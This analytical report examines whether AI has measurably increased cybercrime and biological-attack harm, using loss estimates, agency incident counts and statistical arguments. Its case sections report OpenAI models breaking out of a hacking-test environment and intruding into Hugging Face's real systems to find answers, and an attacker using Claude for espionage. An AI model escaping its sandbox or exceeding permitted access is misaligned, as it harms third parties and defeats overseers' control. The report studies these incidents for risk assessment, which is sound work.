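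In 2024, cybercrime victims reported to the FBI that they had lost $16.6 billion. Most of these victims were American, and most victims of cybercrime never report it. If losses in other countries are proportional to the size of their economies, the FBI's figure implies worldwide losses of about $630 billion if 10% of victims report, or about $70 billion if 90% do.

The $500 billion estimate is rough, even though it relies on surveys, which also reach people who don't report crimes. The business figure comes from a British survey in which 43% of firms had a breach or attack, 16% of those suffered a bad outcome, and the worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Lukosiute and colleagues assume that a firm's total losses are three times the cost of its worst incident, then scale up to the world economy. The same inputs imply losses of about £4.3 billion a year for Britain. Government research puts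 the cost to British organisations at £14.7 billion, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. That is more than three times as much, though the two figures may not cover the same costs.

The figure for individuals comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 Americans, and it depends heavily on the share of cybercrime that the survey covered. The six types of crime in the survey made up about 30% of cybercrime against individuals in FBI data for 2019, but only 14% by 2024. The published calculation uses 30%. Using 14% instead would raise the estimate from about $200 billion to about $445 billion.

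### How large a rise could go unseen

If AI increased losses by 20%, they would rise by $100 billion a year, close to the level classed as severe in OpenAI's framework. But $600 billion fits the interval about as well as $500 billion does, and Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect such a rise directly in the totals. The table compares increases of different sizes with other things that could affect the figures similarly.

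| Rise caused by AI | Added losses a year | What else could change the figures by about as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $1 billion | Four attacks like the one on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, which cost the company about £196 million directly |
| 2% | $10 billion | One attack as costly as the highest estimates for WannaCry |
| 20% | $100 billion | 12% of victims reporting their losses instead of 10%, in an estimate based on police reports |
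| 100% | $500 billion | The true figure being at the top of the interval all along |

The wide interval somewhat overstates the problem, because errors that stay the same each year mostly cancel out when researchers repeat the same survey. A method that always misses half of all losses would still show a 20% rise in losses. Errors that change from year to year can distort the trend, for example if the survey starts covering a larger share of crime. The British survey has cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses, so its average could also change a lot depending on whether one very large employer took part.

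According to BetaNews' *Who's paying the price of cybercrime?*, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose by 32.8% between 2023 and 2024, well before any model could complete an attack on a whole practice network. Two more years of growth at that rate would take them from $16.6 billion to about $29 billion, so reported losses of that size in 2026 would not be evidence of a jump in harm.

The total also includes spending on defence, so a company that buys more protection after reading about Astra adds to the measured damage even if nobody attacks it. But the total leaves out stolen intellectual property, so a successful spying campaign may hardly affect it.

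### Two cases

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Lukosiute and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that the attacker used Claude to search databases, extract data and sort it by intelligence value. This is good evidence that someone has used a leading model for serious spying, though it comes from the company that makes the model. Anthropic could see this campaign because it ran on Anthropic's own service, but it could not have seen a similar one run on a downloaded model. The disclosed cases therefore probably reflect where companies can look more than how often such attacks happen.

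The second case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that autonomous AI agents ran the whole intrusion and reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets. Even with a full log of the attack, the company didn't know which model was responsible.

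Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had done it. During a test of hacking ability, the models broke out of the test environment and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers. OpenAI concluded that abilities seen in tests carry over to the real world. The incident supports that conclusion better than any practice network could, because the target was a real company with real defenders. But no criminal was involved, and OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyber tasks and turned off the usual filters. So the incident doesn't show that criminals can do the same with the released models, or that any have tried.

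It also shows how hard it is to attribute an attack. Investigators identified the models because OpenAI examined its own records and reported what it found. A criminal wouldn't come forward, and someone investigating an ordinary theft may never learn whether the thief used AI.

One case is enough to prove that an attack involving AI can happen, but to show that such attacks have become common, researchers need to know what share of all attacks involved AI and whether that share is rising. They cannot get those numbers from either company's account.

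### What the agencies have counted

National agencies have records of many more attacks. In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and lead to more frequent and intense threats. The table compares the NCSC's later counts with those for the two previous years, which come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025).

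| Year to the end of August | Reports received | Incidents needing support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6% in the latest year, while nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. A fall that large is very unlikely to be chance, but it could mean there were fewer serious attacks, defences improved, or the agency classified incidents differently. The earlier rise, from 89 to 204, is just as hard to interpret, and it came before the models that caused most concern.

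Serious incidents are also too few to show a moderate effect. If they happen independently at an average rate of 80 a year, chance alone will often move the yearly count by up to 18 in either direction. A 20% increase, to 96, would fall within that range.

The timing limits what the 2026 figures can show. The first models to complete The Last Ones did so in April, and the NCSC's counts for the year end on 31 August, three days before OpenAI released Astra.

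More recent statements describe growing AI capability and concern, but not yet a measured rise in harm. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) said that AI was already making intrusions more efficient, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). In November the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that people were finding far more software flaws, while experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that use them. The title of the NCSC's December post on the Astra results, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), also refers to capability.

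If the counts rise, AI won't be the only possible cause. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and believed about three-quarters were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026). Hostile governments may attack more often because a conflict has worsened. Researchers could partly separate this cause from AI by comparing types of attack that AI should make much easier with types it should barely affect. If both rise equally, something other than AI is probably responsible.

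### Why a quiet period says little about biology

No known biological attack has involved help from an AI model. About 18 months have passed since Anthropic and OpenAI began treating models as possibly dangerous in biology in 2025.

Eighteen months without a serious attack is far too short a period to show whether AI has raised the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of such an attack is 1% a year without AI, and someone thinks there is a 50% chance that models have raised it to 10%. The chance of seeing no attack in eighteen months is 98.5% at the lower rate and 85% at the higher one, so this person should lower the 50% only to 46%.

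The companies' thresholds concern what people could do with a model's full help, but the public has mostly had versions with filters against biological misuse. A lack of known attacks could therefore mean either that a model is harmless or that good filters are preventing misuse of a dangerous one. An attack may also take a year or more to prepare, and governments may keep failed plots secret.

Catastrophic cyberattacks raise the same difficulty. A July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, summarised in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, considers an attack on the US power grid that leaves around 100 million people without electricity for about a week. Such an attack would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. A failed attack on Poland's grid in December 2025, which the UK and the EU blamed on Russia's security service, could have cut off 500,000 people. Years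 without an attack as large as the one in the report would be normal with or without AI.

Events that are more common than attacks could give earlier evidence. In biology these include arrests, suspicious orders for materials, and serious attempts to get harmful help from a model. But companies see such attempts only on their own services, and a rise in the number they detect could mean that their detection had improved.

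### Why a jump might be missing

So far nobody has shown a jump in cybercrime losses that matches the jump in models' abilities. There may have been one that was too small or too recent to detect. If there was none, several explanations are possible, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards worked | Companies block many capable attackers, who move to downloadable models | OpenAI believes its normal safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in |
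| Defenders gained as well | Attempts rise but fewer succeed, and losses shift to poorly protected victims | People are finding and fixing far more flaws, without a matching rise in attacks |
| Attackers adopt AI slowly | Signs of AI use are rare at first, then spread even without a new model | Most successful attacks still use familiar methods |
| The threshold was in the wrong place | Attackers use capable models freely, defences stay the same, and harm still doesn't rise | Very little, because access to the strongest models is limited |

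The evidence that safeguards work is thin. Axios reports that OpenAI based its belief in them on tests it ran after the incident. Those tests cover only one break-in by models trying to cheat on an exam, and a person deliberately trying to get past the safeguards might do better. Records of blocked attempts would be more convincing, especially if companies showed that the same people later succeeded with a less protected model.

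There is more evidence that defenders have gained. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, and a British government trial of AI on its own networks found hundreds of possible security problems. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they control the systems under attack, but Martin notes that it also warns this depends on investment. Fixes also work only once they are installed, and even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that already have fixes. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that large companies and rich countries spend the most on security, so losses at hospitals and small firms could rise while total losses stay flat.

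Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the break-in it had suffered, the models' filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, instead.

Attackers' use of familiar methods is weak evidence that they have been slow to adopt AI. According to Constantin, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four well-known ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. But the NCSC expects AI mainly to increase attackers' "speed, scale and efficiency" (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026), and a phishing attack that AI made ten times cheaper would still count as phishing.

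Lukosiute and colleagues suggest tracking criminals' adoption of AI more directly, by looking for AI-written code in malware, discussions on criminal forums and changes in whom fraud operations hire. A standing panel of experts would combine this evidence with test results and incident reports. Such signs would show that criminals use AI, but not necessarily that they do more damage with it. For example, a gang that replaces half its staff with a model could lower its costs while stealing the same amount.

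Slow adoption and limited access seem the most likely explanations for now, mainly because so little time has passed. The threshold will be easier to judge once attackers can freely use a model as capable as Astra. If downloadable models stay about seven months behind the leading ones, people could download one by spring 2027. If losses then rose quickly, that would suggest restrictions had been holding attackers back. If losses stayed flat for a year or two while criminals were clearly using the model, restrictions could no longer explain it, and researchers would have to find out whether better defences had kept losses down or the threshold was too low.
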